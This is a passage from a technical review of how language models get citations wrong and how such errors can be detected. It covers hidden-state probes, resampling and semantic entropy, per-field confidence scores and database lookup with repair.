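Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. For example, a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago may help a model complete a sentence about where Obama studied, but it could also make the model say that he was born there. If both answers come from the same process, a probe will have trouble telling which one is true.

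Researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they ran each question again while preventing the model from attending to the person's name, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that it depended heavily on the person. They called the other errors "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

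The table shows how well five signals separated each kind of error from Llama's correct answers, as AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The answer's probability and the person's popularity were no better than guessing at detecting associated errors. Mistral showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones.

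Associated errors were most common for well-known people. In the least popular group, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, 14% were associated and 34% unassociated, so nearly 30% of the errors were associated. If references behave the same way, errors about famous papers will be rarer but harder to detect. GPT-4.1 placed the Switch Transformers paper at NeurIPS, which could be an associated error, since the conference is strongly linked to the field and to one of the paper's authors.

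Cheang and colleagues also trained the models to decline questions that they would answer wrongly. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors worked poorly even for errors of the same kind, with a refusal rate of 33%.

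The labeling method can misclassify errors, because an answer can depend on a name even when the model has stored no link between the two. For example, a model asked for the father of someone named Kennedy might guess another Kennedy from the surname. Blocking attention to the name would change that guess, so the method would label the error "associated" even though the model had recalled nothing about the person.

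Cheang and colleagues also selected associated errors for resembling correct answers on one internal measure, so it is less surprising that the two resemble each other internally. They partly addressed this by corrupting the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which the labeling had not involved. This again affected correct answers and associated errors similarly.

### Why the author probe scored higher

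The author probe's best score of 0.935 is far above the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues reached for associated errors. Part of the difference comes from the mix of errors. In lists of 15 references, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 59.8% of titles and 86.9% of author lists wrong. If every reference with a wrong title also has a wrong author list, 69% of the wrong author lists come from such references. Many of those papers don't exist, so their author lists are probably more like unassociated errors, which are easy to detect.

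This mix can't explain the whole difference. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. Suppose the probe perfectly detected the wrong authors in every reference with a wrong title, and call its score for the remaining errors *x*. Then

0.935 = 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × *x*

and *x* is about 0.79. (This assumes that the author lists are of similar length, because the probe scores each token separately.) So the probe must also have done fairly well on wrong authors attached to a right title.

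One possible reason is that the hidden states Cheang and colleagues used came from the question, before the model answered, whereas the author probe read names already in the text. GPT-4o could often pick out an author list that it had failed to produce, and a model rereading its own reference might likewise detect that a name doesn't fit the title. If so, a check after writing could catch errors that can't be detected beforehand. But the author probe may only have learned to recognize famous names, or papers that were also in its training set.

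A harder test would start with correct references and replace one co-author with someone who often works with the first author, as Zhong and colleagues did in their multiple-choice test. The wrong name would be as plausible as the right one, and every paper would be real. A probe that still detected the swap would be useful for finding near misses.

Newer tools describe hidden states in words instead of giving a score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that learns to do this without labeled examples. A description might reveal that a model took a venue from another paper. But if the model recalls correct venues and substitutes wrong ones through the same process, the descriptions might look the same in both cases.

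### Asking the model again

A user of a commercial model usually can't see its hidden states, but can ask the same question several times and compare the answers field by field. If ten answers have the same title but ten different page ranges, the page range is the part to distrust. Comparing whole references would show only that all ten answers differ, and would miss the agreement on the title.

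Different wordings of the same value complicate the comparison. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by first grouping answers that have the same meaning. In its simplest form, it is

entropy = −Σ *p*(*g*) log₂ *p*(*g*)

where *p*(*g*) is the share of answers in group *g*. It is zero when all the answers agree. Suppose that five of ten answers give the venue as "JMLR", three as "Journal of Machine Learning Research" and two as "NeurIPS". Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. Putting the first two in one group, since they name the same journal, lowers it to 0.72.

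Cheang and colleagues tested a similar method by taking five answers to each question and scoring how consistent their meanings were. The AUROC was about 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones in both models.

A wrong field that stays the same across samples will pass any such test, because repeated sampling measures how likely a model is to give an answer, not whether the answer is right. For example, when Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. At that probability, "BMW" would be the majority answer in 91% of sets of five samples, and in a higher share of larger sets.

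The prompt can also make a model repeat the same wrong value for a field. For example, a model that copied the example year from Niimi's template would give 2023 every time someone ran the prompt.

Fields in the same answer also influence one another. Once GPT-4.1 has written "NeurIPS" and "2023", volume 36 follows, and regenerating only the volume would probably give 36 again. It is therefore better to ask for each field in a separate conversation that gives only the title.

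Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai used questions of this kind in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024) to detect papers that don't exist. They gave the model a title and asked it several times who wrote the paper, instead of asking whether the reference was real. The answers should agree if the paper is real and vary if the model made it up. According to Szeider, these indirect questions reduced false discovery rates (the share of accepted references that are false) by 20 to 30%.

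Later results suggest that the method would also reject many real papers. When Zhong and colleagues tested models on real papers with 256 citations or fewer, at least 85% of the author names the models gave were wrong. If those wrong names vary from one attempt to the next, the method will treat a real but obscure paper as invented. Disagreement about the authors is therefore better evidence that the author list is unreliable than that the paper is fake.

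Agreement doesn't prove that a paper exists, either. A model could well name the same plausible team every time, such as Schleider, Abel and Weisz for the nonexistent article attributed to them.

The same approach could work for the venue, year and pages. One could also reverse the question, giving the venue, volume and pages and asking for the title. A right answer would be strong evidence that the model has stored those details, but a wrong answer would be much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since models often fail to recall facts in reverse.

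### Why one score per reference misleads

A single confidence score for a whole reference doesn't show which part is likely to be wrong. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the verifiable references had a wrong author list in 48.3% of cases, a wrong year in 4.2% and a wrong journal in 2.9%. If the score were the average chance that a field is right, it would be 81.5%, which sounds fairly safe, but the author list is right only 51.7% of the time. If it were the chance that all the fields are right, it would be about 48%, and a reader might discard a reference whose year and journal are almost certainly correct. With either score, the reader wouldn't know to check the authors, where 87% of these errors are.

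A separate score for each field still needs careful interpretation. Imagine a detector that flags 80% of wrong fields and, by mistake, 20% of right ones. For 100 references with the error rates above, it would give these results:

| Field | Wrong | Wrong and flagged | Right but flagged | Chance that a flagged field is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 48.3 | 38.6 | 10.3 | 79% |
| Year | 4.2 | 3.4 | 19.2 | 15% |
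| Journal | 2.9 | 2.3 | 19.4 | 11% |

The detector is equally good at finding errors in all three fields, but a flagged author list is probably wrong and a flagged journal is probably right. For the year and journal together, a reader would have to check about 39 false alarms to find six errors. It would make sense to flag those fields only when the evidence is much stronger.

The chance that a flagged author list is wrong also depends on how often the model gets author lists wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 21.3% of these lists wrong, and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 78.4% wrong. With the same detector, a flagged list would have a 52% chance of being wrong for Opus 4.6 and a 94% chance for DeepSeek-V3.1.

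### Checking against a database

Searching databases can settle many of these cases without relying on the model's memory. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a search helps. They collected 982 real physics references and left about a third unchanged. GPT-4o-mini altered details such as an author, year or identifier in another third, and rewrote the rest as references to papers that don't exist. A checker then had to classify each reference as one of these three kinds.

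Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70.1% of the time from memory and 81.6% of the time with web search. The researchers' own system was right 88.9% of the time. It looks for the closest real paper in scholarly databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then has a language model compare that record with the reference.

Khajavi and colleagues found that references with altered details were harder to identify than invented ones. They measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a checker finds most cases and raises few false alarms. Their system scored 98.3 on invented references and 81.7 on altered ones, while Claude, working from memory, scored 82.1 and 58.2. GPT-4o-mini made the alterations on request, so the results may not apply to the errors models make when recalling references.

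A database can also repair a reference once the right record has been found. In Rao and Callison-Burch's benchmark, the three models first wrote entries with web search. A program then fetched the paper's record from the Zotero Translation Server, which draws on several databases, and gave both versions to the model. The model was told to replace its own details with the database's if the titles matched. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%. Only 0.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong.

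Letting the model look up the record itself while writing the entry worked less well than making the lookup and the revision separate steps. GPT-5 got 86.7% of fields right with the combined method and 92.5% with separate steps. The two models tested with the combined method, GPT-5 and Claude, introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields they had previously got right.

These gains may be somewhat overstated because the benchmark's correct answers also came largely from Zotero. Rao and Callison-Burch checked for this by comparing subjects. The share of fully correct entries rose by 32.2 points in AI, medicine and quantum computing, where they had also consulted a second database, and by 13.4 points in materials science, where they had not. If the shared source had inflated the results, we would expect the larger gain in materials science. But the second database covered only 22 of the 250 quantum-computing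 papers they first selected, so the comparison is a weak check for that subject.

Repair mostly failed when the model had chosen the wrong paper. Of the entries with one or two wrong fields, 57.9% became fully correct, compared with two of the 14 in which at least three fields came from another source. When the model did its own lookup, these repairs failed because it searched for the paper it had wrongly chosen, and the database returned an accurate record of that paper.

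When the lookup was a separate step, the program apparently searched with the URL, DOI or title from the benchmark's own record, so it could find the right paper even if the model had not. But the model was instructed to keep its own entry if the titles differed. This rule stops a bad database match from replacing a correct entry, but it also leaves an entry for the wrong paper in place. The 78.3% therefore shows how well repair works when the program starts with the right paper's details. A user who has only the model's entry would have to search with details that may be wrong.

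Szeider had a program, rather than the language model, write the final entry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used vague descriptions to search a computer-science database for papers, and the program then copied the record Claude chose into a file. This gave a perfect entry in 82.7% of cases, compared with 47.1% when Claude wrote the entry from the database results and 28.2% with web search alone. Direct copying prevents an error Claude sometimes made with web search, which was to change unfamiliar names into more common ones, such as "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad".

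Claude still chose the wrong paper in 15 to 19% of cases with each of the three methods. Some requests, such as "Chaki ieee25", were too vague to identify one paper. A copied record of the wrong paper is also harder to notice than a near miss, because all its fields are real and consistent. Szeider suggests showing the user the possible matches and asking which paper they meant.
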